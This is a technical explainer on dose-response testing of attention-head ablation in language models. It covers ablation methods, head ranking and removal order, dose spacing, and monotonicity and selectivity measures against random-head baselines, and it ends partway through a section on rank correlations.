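# Dose-response testing of circuit ablation: monotonicity and selectivity against random-head baselines

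## What a graded ablation test asks

A dose-response test of circuit ablation checks the claim that a circuit, a small set of components in a trained neural network, produces some behaviour. The network is usually a language model. Researchers disable more and more of the circuit and measure how much the behaviour worsens at each step. They compare this with the effect of disabling equal numbers of randomly chosen components. If the claim is right, the behaviour should worsen steadily as more of the circuit is disabled, and by more than it does under random damage. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks.

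### Attention heads, the residual stream and circuits

Transformer language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At the end of the sequence, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. A higher logit gives a token a higher probability of being next. Between input and output, each token position carries a long vector of numbers called the residual stream, which Li and Subramani (2026) describe in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* as a shared communication channel running through the model. Each component reads from the stream, performs a computation and adds its output back.

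Attention heads and MLP blocks both do this. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. It assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, then writes a transformed version of the information at the heavily weighted ones into the current position. An MLP block is a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. GPT-2 small, the model in most of the examples below, has 124 million parameters and 144 attention heads, with 12 in each of its 12 layers.

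The adding is what makes it possible to remove a head cleanly. If x is the residual stream as it enters a layer, and h₁ to h₁₂ are the layer's heads, the stream after the attention step is

x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x).

A researcher can remove one term of this sum without changing the other eleven. But components in later layers read the altered stream, so their outputs can change too, which is a good part of why ablations are hard to interpret.

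A circuit is a subgraph of a model, made up of some of its components and the connections between them, that accounts for a behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied a simple example, a pair of attention heads that copies patterns. One head writes information about the previous token into each position. A head in a later layer uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the logit of the token that followed it. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the pair promotes "sat".

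Published circuits are hypotheses about the model, and their boundaries depend on the search that produced them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated runs of an automated search on one copying task produced structurally different subgraphs that carried out the same computation. Proposed circuits therefore need tests that could show they are wrong.

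### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

The standard worked example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies indirect object identification (IOI). Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, and John, who appears twice, is the subject. One way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that occurs more than once, and output the one that is left.

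The score is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. Over 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. Logits are logarithmic, so a difference of 3.56 means the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The score suits a graded test because it is continuous and can fall from 3.5 to 2.5, for example, while the model still prefers the same name.

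Wang and colleagues attributed the behaviour to 26 heads in seven classes. Some of them detect that a name has occurred before, and four others, the S-inhibition heads, use this signal to steer later heads away from the repeated name. Three classes near the output matter most for what follows:

- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Backup name mover heads do little of this in the intact model, but take over the copying when the name movers are gone.
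- Negative name mover heads write against the name they attend to, and so lower the score.

The 26 heads in the IOI circuit kept 87% of the model's score when every other head was switched off. That experiment tests whether the circuit is sufficient. A dose-response test removes the circuit and keeps the rest, to test whether the model needs it. The IOI circuit is awkward to test this way because it contains heads that fill in for others and heads that oppose the behaviour, but this is also a good reason to use it. GPT-2 small is much smaller than current models, but researchers still tried out new ablation methods on this circuit in 2026.

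### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablating a head means replacing its output with something that no longer carries its normal contribution. Researchers commonly use three replacements. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over a reference set of texts, and resample ablation uses the head's output on a different text, called the donor.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output on a given text into its average and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. In the same terms, resampling keeps the average and replaces the deviation with one from another text.

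Wang and colleagues objected to setting a head's output to zero because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant offset. They also found the results noisy. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, adds that a head output of exactly zero did not occur in training, so part of any measured harm may come from giving later layers unfamiliar input and not from the loss of a computation.

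The results of mean ablation depend on the choice of reference set. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the repetition, which is the information the circuit uses. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. Mean ablation can also be too weak. In a pilot for *Thinking Sparks!*, the workable versions often barely separated one group of heads from another. The study returned to zero ablation, with the caveat that a large effect shows only that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

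Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that all three methods are points on one scale, and that researchers rarely know which point they have picked. They take two prompts with opposite correct answers and measure one component's activation on each. On their scale, +1 is the activation on the original prompt, −1 is the activation on the partner prompt, and 0 is the midpoint, where the component no longer distinguishes the two. As an invented example, suppose the activation is 6 on the original and 2 on the partner, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the activation to zero lands at −2, well past the partner's value, so the intervention pushes the model towards the wrong answer when the researcher meant only to remove support for the right one. If the average activation over the dataset is 5, mean ablation lands at +0.5 and leaves half of the signal in place. Researchers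 could report either of these very different interventions as having "removed" the component.

Makou and colleagues warn that these differences can change which circuit a search finds. But Li and Subramani got the same results when they repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation, so the differences do not affect every conclusion.

### From a single ablation to a removal curve

If ablating all 26 IOI heads at once makes the logit difference collapse, that is weaker evidence for the circuit than it looks. The main reason, as Li and Subramani explain, is that removing any set of components reduces the network's capacity, so some loss is expected even when the components have nothing to do with the task. They therefore compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and mix of component types. Removing the circuit did clearly more harm on most of their six tasks, but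 on a Boolean logic task it reduced accuracy only slightly more than removing the random set.

At a large enough dose, comparing the chosen heads with a control stops being informative. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Llama3-70B on continuing patterns such as ABA or ABB made of arbitrary tokens. They ranked heads by how strongly each one influenced the answer, then ablated the top one, the top two, and so on through the whole model. As a control, they replaced each chosen head with the lowest-ranked head in the same layer and ablated that instead. The probability of the correct answer fell rapidly to zero when they ablated the top-ranked heads. In the control it also reached zero, but only after they had ablated nearly all the heads. A single measurement near the end of these curves would therefore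 show no difference between the two conditions. The difference appears earlier, where ablating a few top-ranked heads does more damage than ablating hundreds of control heads.

A single total also doesn't show which heads cause the harm. If removing 26 heads destroys the behaviour, all 26 may contribute, or only three. Removing them one at a time, without restoring any, gives an increment for each head, which is the additional harm from losing it after the earlier heads are gone.

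The dose-response test turns these considerations into two predictions. Write F for the model's average score on the task, and S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on for growing sets of circuit heads, where Sₖ contains k heads and each set contains the one before. The harm at dose k is

D(Sₖ) = F(intact model) − F(model with Sₖ ablated),

which is positive when the behaviour has worsened. The plot of harm against dose is the removal curve. One prediction is monotonicity: D(Sₖ₊₁) should be at least as large as D(Sₖ), within measurement error. The other is selectivity: D(Sₖ) should exceed the harm from ablating k heads drawn at random.

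Monotonicity and selectivity are each weak evidence alone. Removing more random heads also tends to do more damage, so a rising curve without a random baseline may reflect only general damage to the model. If ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating random heads at a single dose, the difference could come from one powerful head that would have had a large effect in any set that included it. A curve that rises at each step and stays above the random baseline is harder to explain in either of these ways.

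*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) uses the test in roughly its current form. It ranked a model's heads twice, once by sensitivity to the content of a reasoning problem and once by sensitivity to its abstract structure. It then ablated the top k heads of each ranking, for every k from zero to half the model's heads. At each k, it also ablated k random heads from outside both sets, repeated this five times, and reported the average with a 95% confidence interval.

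The dose can be the strength of the ablation instead of the number of heads ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) keeps the set of heads fixed and multiplies the output of the primary IOI heads by 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The IOI score fell at every step.

### Where the reasoning comes from

The idea that a graded response is better evidence of causation than a simple difference is much older than neural networks. The medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill gave its best-known statement in *The Environment and Disease* (Hill, 1965), which offers nine considerations for judging whether an observed association between an exposure and an illness is causal. The fifth is the "biological gradient", or dose-response curve. In his example, the yearly death rate from lung cancer among British doctors was 0.07 per 1,000 in non-smokers, 0.57 in those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39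 at 15 to 24, and 2.27 at 25 or more. Hill thought this steady rise added a great deal to the simpler evidence that smokers die of the disease more often than non-smokers.

Bradford Hill did not require a dose-response gradient to infer causation. He wrote that if heavier smokers had died less often than light smokers, the case that smoking causes lung cancer would have been "weakened, though not necessarily destroyed", and would have needed a more complex relationship to support it. He thought none of his nine considerations was indispensable or gave indisputable evidence.

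Later epidemiologists have described how a cause can fail to produce a gradient. *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, a review of Hill's list, points to thresholds, as with allergens. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* mentions inhaled corticosteroids in asthma patients, a presumably causal treatment for which studies found no dose-response relationship with lung function. Confounding can also produce a gradient. In an example from *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, tuberculosis might rise with alcohol consumption because both rise with overcrowding.

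Researchers running ablation experiments are better placed than Hill was, because they set the dose and run the same prompts through the same model each time. Overcrowding has no direct counterpart, but general damage to the network plays a similar part. It too grows with every head removed, and it can produce a clear gradient for a set of heads with no special role. The random-head baseline measures this damage. A model with spare components could easily show a threshold in its response to ablation.

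The closest precursor in machine learning is a study of pruning. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) investigated how many attention heads a trained transformer could do without. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, credits them with introducing head ablation. They used a translation model and BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They set heads to zero one at a time and found that most made no appreciable difference. In one part of the translation model, only eight of the 96 heads significantly changed the score when removed, and four of those removals improved it.

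Michel and colleagues then removed heads cumulatively, a tenth of the total at each step, and plotted the score. The translation model lost about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% before performance dropped noticeably, and then it fell sharply. These plots are effectively removal curves, but they start with the least important heads because the goal was a smaller and faster model. A circuit test removes the most important heads first, and performance should drop immediately. A long flat stretch, which is useful for pruning, would therefore be evidence against a circuit. The shape of the curve also depended on how the heads were ranked. Ranking them by an importance score computed from the gradient of the model's loss gave better pruning curves than ranking them by how much performance dropped when each was removed alone.

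## Measuring each head's effect and fixing the order of removal

Researchers usually order heads for removal by individual effect, the harm from ablating each head alone. This is simple to measure, but the result depends on where in the layer they intervene, how they score the output, what they replace the head with and which prompts they use. A mistake in any of these affects the whole removal curve.

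### Zeroing a head before the output projection

Each attention head in GPT-2 small produces a vector of 64 numbers at each token position. The layer joins the vectors of its 12 heads end to end, giving 768 numbers, and multiplies them by a matrix called the output projection. The result goes into the residual stream. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, write this step as a sum over the H heads of a layer:

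Attn(x) = O₁W₁ + O₂W₂ + … + O_H W_H.

Here O₁ is the first head's vector and W₁ is the block of the projection matrix that multiplies it. Setting O₁ to zero therefore removes only the first head's term.

The projection also outputs 768 numbers, but each one mixes contributions from all 12 heads. Zeroing the first 64 therefore does not remove the first head, although the code runs without an error. Suppose a layer has two heads that each produce a single number, 2 and 1. The first head's row of the matrix is (1, 3) and the second's is (4, 1), so the layer writes 2 × (1, 3) + 1 × (4, 1) = (6, 7). Removing the first head correctly leaves (4, 1). Zeroing the first output number gives (0, 7), which keeps most of the first head's contribution and loses most of the second's.

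Huang found this error while auditing an existing ablation program, then measured how much it matters, using GPT-2 small and a copying task. Each prompt lists four common words and repeats the first three, and the model should supply the fourth. Huang ablated each of the 144 heads alone, once with the wrong hook and once with the right one. A hook is code that reads or changes values at a chosen point in the model. Huang measured harm as the fall in the log-probability of the correct word.

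Across the 144 heads, the correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. On DistilGPT2, a smaller six-layer model from the same family, the correlation was 0.001, again with no overlap in the top five. The numbers may differ in other model families, but the error is possible in any model that mixes its heads this way.

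A random-head baseline would not reliably expose the error. Researchers would use the same wrong hook on the random heads, and zeroing the slices they had ranked highest could still do more damage than zeroing random ones. They could then get a steep, selective curve for heads they had never ablated. Huang guards against this with automatic tests on a small GPT-2 configuration, which confirm that the hook zeroes only the requested head's slice of the projection's input and that removing the hook restores the original output.

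The researcher also has to choose which token positions to ablate. Kadir and colleagues ablated every position, because a head can write information at an early position that a later layer then reads. Ablating only the last position, where the answer appears, would not remove that information. Their models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their inputs, but each head still has its own term in the sum, so the researcher can remove it separately.

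### A score that can register partial harm

Accuracy is a poor score for ranking heads when the model gets almost everything right or almost everything wrong. In Huang's experiments, GPT-2 small scored 99.5% on copying and 0.0% on simple addition. Addition accuracy could not fall any further, so it could not reveal harm from removing any head. Copying accuracy could reflect a large loss, but not one that left the correct word as the model's first choice.

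Log-probability can change in both cases. Its average was −0.83 nats (natural-log units) on copying, a probability of about 44%, and −7.44 nats on addition. On fresh prompts, the five heads that Huang ranked highest had an average individual effect of 0.412 nats, which would lower the probability from 44% to about 29%. As long as every other word stays below 29%, the model still answers correctly and accuracy does not fall.

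The ceiling problem depends on the model as well as the task. DistilGPT2 scored 90.0% on the same copying task, so the ceiling was less of a problem there. Even with a graded score, addition is not a suitable target for a circuit claim about GPT-2 small. Removing a head can still lower the log-probability of the right answer, but the model never gave that answer even with all its heads intact. Huang used addition only as a control task.

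Log-probability also takes little compute. For an answer of several tokens, Huang adds up the log-probabilities of the correct tokens, each given the correct tokens before it. This requires only one forward pass (one run of the text through the model), and the model doesn't have to generate anything.

The logit difference from the IOI task is another graded score. It changes only when the gap between the two names' logits changes, whereas the log-probability of "Mary" also falls if the model becomes more likely to continue with "the".

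Different scores can rank the heads differently. In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) ablated each of 128 heads in a masked autoencoder, a vision model that fills in hidden parts of an image. On a task that required completing the edges of an illusory shape, rankings by two measures of how accurately the model placed the edges shared 15 of their top 16 heads, but a ranking by edge strength agreed with them only modestly. On a second task, continuing a broken contour, the top 16 heads included none of the top 16 from either accuracy measure. The researcher should therefore choose the score before ranking the heads and use the same one for the removal curve.

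### How the replacement value changes the ranking

Zero, mean and resample ablation can rank the same heads differently. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why by distinguishing two kinds of harm, deletion and spoofing. Deletion means that later components lose the information the head carried about the current prompt, and it is the only one of the two that reflects what the head contributes. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value gives later components false information, so that they may process the prompt as if it were a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

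Their own method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least harm, found by gradient descent starting from the mean. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so the deletion is complete, and the spoofing is as small as a constant allows. On the IOI task, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much harm as zero ablation for the median component, and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So for a typical component, most of the harm from zero ablation comes from spoofing.

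Spoofing doesn't inflate every head's effect in proportion, so it can change their order. Li and Janson ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLP blocks by each ablation method and compared the rankings with one from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a matching prompt with different names. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the components, was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean, 0.828 for resample and 0.907 for optimal. Counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard, because a matching prompt can leave some useful information in place. Even so, a correlation of 0.590 allows large differences near the top of the list, where the first doses come from.

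One pilot comparison for *Thinking Sparks!* used mean ablation on two sets of five heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, tested on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. One set came from a circuit in the reasoning model and the other from a circuit in the base model it was trained from. Ablating either set lowered the score from about 60 to about 50, so mean ablation did not distinguish between them.

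Zero ablation did separate two such sets in the main experiments, which ablated around five to ten heads at a time. On the same competition problems, the model scored 66.2 intact, 59.0 without the reasoning heads and 53.0 without the base-model heads, so the base-model heads appeared to matter more. The order was reversed on the harder 2025 AIME, where the model scored 26.6 intact, 16.6 without the reasoning heads and 23.3 without the base-model heads.

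Larger differences between groups are not enough reason to prefer zero ablation. The two sets in the pilot may have mattered equally, and some of the gap under zero ablation may be spoofing. For a task with a fixed template, such as IOI, mean ablation with a well-chosen reference set is the better default. Open-ended problems vary so much in length and content that a suitable reference set may not exist, and zero ablation may be the only practical option. In either case, the researcher can repeat the ranking with a second replacement value and see whether the same heads rank highest. Huang used zero ablation throughout and lists this as a check that the audit did not run.

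### Separate prompts for ranking and testing

A head's measured effect is its true effect plus error from the particular prompts. Heads rank near the top partly because they matter and partly because this error raised their measured effect. If the researcher then measures the removal curve on the same prompts, the same errors also inflate the apparent effect of removing those heads.

Suppose none of 144 heads has a true effect, and the measurements have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The five highest readings would still average about 0.11 nats. Five randomly drawn heads would average about zero, so the chosen heads would appear selective. On new prompts, the chosen heads' average would also drop to about zero. The same bias can make the curve look monotonic, because the heads whose removal appeared most harmful come first.

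The remedy is to rank the heads on a discovery set and measure the curve on a held-out set. Huang generated 200 copying prompts and divided them into halves of 100 before measuring any head. The rankings from the two halves had a rank correlation of 0.974 over all 144 heads, and 0.957 for DistilGPT2. In the held-out half, the top five heads still had an average effect of 0.412 nats (95% confidence interval 0.353 to 0.474). In this case, 100 prompts were enough to rank the heads with little noise.

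Huang tried only one way of dividing the prompts, and both halves came from the same template and word list. The result is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of copying. A stable ranking can also be wrong, since an incorrect hook might well give consistent results in both halves.

A stable ranking also does not show what the heads do. Four of Huang's top five heads are in the first two layers, and the fifth is in the last layer. Huang claims only that removing these heads hurts the task more than removing random heads does, not that they carry out the copying pattern of induction heads.

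Li and colleagues ranked the heads in their vision model on 24 images by swapping each head's activations between intact and disrupted contours. They kept that order fixed and zeroed the top 1, 4, 8, 16, 24 and 32 heads on 40 held-out images. The average reconstruction error rose at every step, from 0.056 with no ablation to 0.081 with 32 heads zeroed. Because they ranked the heads with one intervention and tested them with another, the rise is unlikely to be an artefact of either method alone.

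### Individual-effect order and greedy order

The simplest order is to remove heads from the largest measured effect to the smallest. If the circuit comes from earlier work, as with the 26 IOI heads, the researcher only needs to rank the heads in it. If there is no published circuit, the researcher can rank every head in the model and treat the top of the list as the proposed circuit, as Huang did.

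The sign of the effect matters when the circuit contains opposing heads, such as the negative name movers. Removing one of these improves the score, so its effect is negative and signed order places it last. Ranking by absolute size would put a strong opposing head near the front, and the curve could fall at an early dose even if every other head had the claimed effect. Signed order is therefore better for a monotonicity test, though absolute order suits a search for heads that influence the behaviour in either direction. The researcher should choose the order before looking at the held-out curve.

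Ranking heads by their individual effects ignores interactions between them. A head can rank low because another head compensates when it is removed. Greedy selection partly corrects for this by measuring again after every removal. It first removes the head with the largest individual effect. It then tests removing each remaining head along with those already removed, removes the one that adds the most harm, and repeats.

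The price is a larger number of runs, where a run is one pass over all the prompts with a given set of heads ablated. Ranking N heads by individual effect takes N runs. Greedy selection of S heads takes N runs for the first head, N − 1 for the second and so on, for a total of

NS − S(S − 1)/2.

*Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a total smaller by S because it starts the count at N − 1. Greedy selection needs 1,395 runs to choose ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, compared with 144 runs for the individual-effect ranking. Putting all 26 IOI heads in greedy order takes 351 runs, which is feasible on a model this small. Huang's entire GPT-2 pipeline finished in 199 seconds on a desktop-class processor without a graphics card.

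Yan and colleagues compared the two methods on gender bias in language models. They replaced the selected heads' attention weights with those from a counterfactual prompt, for example one with "he" in place of "she", and looked for the set of heads that changed a bias measure the most. Choosing that set is the same problem as choosing which heads to remove, although this intervention doesn't remove any. The scores below are for sets containing 10% and 40% of each model's heads, and a higher score means a larger change in the measure.

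| Model and dataset | Individual, 10% | Greedy, 10% | Individual, 40% | Greedy, 40% | Individual, minutes | Greedy, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, WinoGender | 0.037 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.050 | 0.50 | 23.03 |
| GPT-2 small, WinoBias | 0.108 | 0.111 | 0.114 | 0.120 | 1.49 | 68.42 |
| GPT-2 medium, WinoGender | 0.191 | 0.208 | 0.205 | 0.237 | 2.76 | 357.28 |
| GPT-2 medium, WinoBias | 0.374 | 0.391 | 0.388 | 0.420 | 8.18 | 1001.50 |

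Greedy selection did better in every row, by 3% to 9% for the smaller sets and by 5% to 16% for the larger ones. It took about 46 times as long on GPT-2 small and more than 120 times as long on GPT-2 medium. The advantage may be somewhat overstated because WinoGender supplied only 44 prompts, and Yan and colleagues chose and scored the heads on the same data, which favours the method that makes more comparisons.

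In Yan and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2-1B, the WinoGender score for heads in individual-effect order fell from 0.450 with 10% of the heads to 0.366 with 40%. A gradient-based search, which they developed as a faster alternative to greedy selection, found sets whose scores rose throughout that range. A removal curve that turns downwards may therefore reflect the order as well as the heads. The gradient-based search doesn't solve this problem for a dose-response test, because it looks for a good set of a given size, and its set of ten heads may not contain its set of five.

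Kadir and colleagues used a form of greedy selection that needs fewer runs on five recent models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The task was to copy a domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. They first ranked every head by individual effect, then ran greedy selection on only the top 30. They stopped after ten heads, or earlier if removing the next head added less than 5% of the harm caused by removing the first. For Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads, this takes at most 1,407 runs, while an unrestricted greedy search for ten heads would take 11,475. The method can miss a head whose loss is fully covered by another, because such a head may not rank in the top 30.

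A separate procedure screened heads by individual effect and then ranked them with further tests. Its sets did about as much damage as the greedy sets but shared few heads with them. The Jaccard overlap, the number of shared heads divided by the number in either set, was between 0.12 and 0.20. Because the ranking also used further tests, this is not a clean comparison of greedy order with order by individual effect. Since different sets can do similar damage, though, a head's absence from one set is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

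For a dose-response test, removing heads in order of individual effect is the better default. This order is based only on single removals, so the held-out curve tests what happens when several heads are removed together. Greedy selection has already searched for the most harmful combinations, which makes a rising curve less surprising. Greedy order is most useful for a second curve when the first is flat or uneven. If the dose extends to the full circuit, both curves end at the same harm because the same heads have been removed.

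### The procedure in pseudocode

In the code below, `score` is the average log-probability or logit difference over a set of prompts. `ablate` replaces the chosen heads' outputs at every position, before the output projection.

```
choose the score, the replacement value and the doses
split the prompts into discovery and held_out

# rank the heads on the discovery prompts
intact = score(model, discovery)
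for each head in circuit:
    effect[head] = intact - score(ablate(model, {head}), discovery)
order = circuit sorted by signed effect, largest first

# optional second order: greedy
greedy = []
while some heads in circuit are not in greedy:
    for each head in circuit that is not in greedy:
        harm[head] = intact - score(ablate(model, greedy + {head}), discovery)
    add the head with the largest harm to the end of greedy

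# keep the order fixed and measure the curve on the held-out prompts
intact = score(model, held_out)
for each k in doses:
    D[k] = intact - score(ablate(model, first k heads of order), held_out)
```

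## Choosing the doses and measuring monotonicity

After fixing the order of removal, the researcher still has to choose how much to remove at each step and how to judge whether harm rises steadily. Both choices can change the conclusion. A coarse grid of doses can miss a dip in the curve, and some common statistics stay the same when a dip gets much deeper.

### Number of heads and strength of removal

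Michel and colleagues expressed head ablation as multiplying each head's output by a mask variable ξ, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the head is removed. Both kinds of dose change these masks.

To vary the number of heads removed, the researcher sets more and more masks to 0 in the fixed order, so each set of removed heads contains the previous one. To vary the strength, the researcher keeps the same heads and multiplies all their outputs by 1 − α, where α runs from 0 (intact) to 1 (removed), as in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. For mean ablation, the researcher instead mixes each head's output with its average in the proportions 1 − α and α. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) uses α as the multiplier itself, so 1 means intact, 0 means removed, and values above 1 amplify the heads.

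Varying the ablation strength and varying the number of ablated heads test different things. Suppose a proposed circuit has 26 heads, but three of them account for its entire effect. A strength curve could rise smoothly throughout, because the three heads weaken together at every dose. A curve over the number of heads would rise for three steps and then go flat. Only the second curve shows that the other 23 heads contribute nothing measurable. Varying the strength is better for finding out whether harm builds gradually or appears only past a threshold.

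It also shows how the heads combine. For small α, the harm is approximately

D(α) ≈ α × (∂F/∂ξ₁ + ∂F/∂ξ₂ + … + ∂F/∂ξₙ),

with the derivatives taken at the intact model. Each head adds its own term, and interactions between heads enter only at higher powers of α. A strength curve can therefore start upwards and bend later. The numerical value of α has no fixed meaning, though. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues propose, a component with activations of 6 and 2 on two opposite prompts already stops distinguishing them at α = 1/3.

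The main dose for testing a claim that a circuit consists of particular heads should be the number of heads ablated. The rest of this section uses "dose" in that sense.

### Spacing the doses and deciding where to stop

The most informative grid includes every head count. This takes little compute for a published circuit, since 26 heads need only 26 runs, and each step of the curve then shows the effect of ablating one more head.

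A roughly geometric grid, in which each dose is a fixed multiple of the last, saves a great deal of computing on larger models. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models to see whether the heads whose outputs most resemble human brain recordings are the ones a model needs to complete patterns such as AAABAAA. For Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, they used 19 doses, removing 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 20, 32, 50, 80 and 125 heads, and so on by factors of about 1.6 until none remained.

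The close spacing at low doses matters because the harm tends to come early. When Pinier and colleagues removed this model's heads in order of estimated causal effect, accuracy fell from 71.5% to below 25%, the chance level for four options, by 125 heads. Eleven of the 19 doses remove 125 heads or fewer. With steps of a tenth of the heads, the first dose would have been 512, after the fall had already happened.

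Percentages make models of different sizes easier to compare. Li and Subramani removed the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30% of components. But 1% of the heads is one or two heads in GPT-2 small and 51 in Llama-3.1-70B, so the same percentage grid can be fine enough for one model and too coarse for another. Even a grid that starts at five heads may miss the initial drop in performance. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that ablating two heads in OLMo 1B, a small open model, left only about 5% of its baseline performance on a synthetic copying test. Removing many more heads made little further difference, so a researcher who began at five would have seen a nearly flat line.

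Gaps between doses can also hide dips. If a grid goes from 8 heads to 16, the curve shows only the combined harm from the eight added heads. Harm could fall at the eleventh head and rise again by the fourteenth, and the curve would not show it. A finding of monotonicity therefore applies only to the doses tested. A reasonable compromise is to test every count up to about ten, space the doses geometrically after that, and then test the skipped counts around any dip.

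The full circuit is the natural largest dose, because the claim covers only the heads in it. The score may reach its minimum before then. In Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy reached zero at 800 heads, so removing more could not lower it. Results at slightly smaller doses are also doubtful. Pinier and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the right token ranked above every other token in the vocabulary. A model guessing among the four options would still score about 25% under this rule. Accuracy well below that suggests that the damaged model often answered with something that was not one of the options, which is a wider failure than losing the pattern.

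A logit difference has no such floor. On the IOI task, a harm of 3.56 means the model no longer prefers either name on average, and any further harm means it prefers the wrong one. The further harm may reflect a real effect of the remaining heads, but the model has already lost the ability under study. The researcher can plot these doses, but a rise in harm beyond chance level should not count as support for the circuit.

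### Why positive individual effects do not guarantee a rising curve

Let S₀ be the empty set, so that D(S₀) = 0, and call the harm added by the k-th removal its marginal harm:

mₖ = D(Sₖ) − D(Sₖ₋₁).

Adding these up from the first head to the k-th cancels every intermediate term and leaves

D(Sₖ) = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ.

The marginal harm mₖ is the added harm from ablating head k after the first k − 1 heads have been ablated. The curve falls at step k exactly when mₖ is negative, so it is monotone over all head counts if and only if every marginal harm is zero or positive.

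The ranking uses individual effects, written e here, which the researcher measures with every other head still in place. A head's individual effect and its marginal harm are the same only for the first head removed. For two heads A and B,

D({A, B}) = e_A + e_B + I,

where I is the interaction, the part of the joint harm that the individual effects do not predict. If A goes first, B's marginal harm is e_B + I. The curve falls whenever I is more negative than −e_B, even if both individual effects are positive.

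Suppose a model scores 3.0 intact, 2.0 without head A, 2.5 without head B and 2.4 without both. Removing A alone does 1.0 of harm and removing B alone does 0.5, so A goes first. Total harm then falls from 1.0 after one removal to 0.6 after two, which makes B's marginal harm −0.4. The interaction is −0.9, the joint harm of 0.6 minus the 1.5 sum of the individual harms.

Something like this could happen in the IOI circuit, where the S-inhibition heads steer the name mover heads away from the repeated name. Without that signal, a name mover might copy the repeated name often enough that removing the head improves performance. The head would still have a positive individual effect, because it copies the correct name in the intact model.

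Removing B first gives a harm of 0.5 and then 0.6, so the curve rises. The same two heads pass in one order and fail in the other, although the total harm is the same. Monotonicity therefore depends on the order of removal as well as the set of heads. Claiming it for every order requires showing that removing any head never reduces harm, whichever others have already been removed. For 26 heads, that means checking 26 × 2²⁵ marginal harms, about 872 million, while a single curve checks only 26. Running a few random orders of the circuit's own heads samples more of them with little extra compute.

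Some evidence suggests that effects measured one at a time can mislead. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scored circuit-finding methods by how well their circuits reproduce a model's behaviour. One method measures the exact effect of ablating each connection alone. On IOI, it gave the best circuits for GPT-2 small, with an error score of 0.02. On the same task, its error for Qwen-2.5 0.5B was 0.49, while a gradient-based approximation scored 0.02 and random circuits scored 0.72. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run the exact method on too few examples. They also point out that separate effects may be a poor guide to the effect of ablating several connections together.

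### Rank correlation, downward share and isotonic fit

Real curves are rarely perfectly monotone, so the researcher needs a measure of how close they come. Take an invented removal curve, with harm in logits:

| Heads removed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 1.75 |

Harm rises overall as more heads are ablated, but it falls by 0.05 between two heads and four, so the third and fourth heads have a combined marginal harm of −0.05.

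Spearman's correlation compares the order of the harms with the order of the doses. Here the harms rank 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. Two ranks are each off by one, so the squared differences sum to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 6 × 2/(5 × 24) = 0.9. Kendall's correlation compares the harms within each pair of doses. Nine of the ten pairs are in the right order and one is not, which gives (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Both calculations leave out dose zero because harm there is zero by definition, so including it would automatically add a well-ordered point.

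Rank correlations don't measure the size of a dip. If harm at four heads were 0.61, the dip would be almost seven times as deep, but the ranks and both correlations would stay the same.

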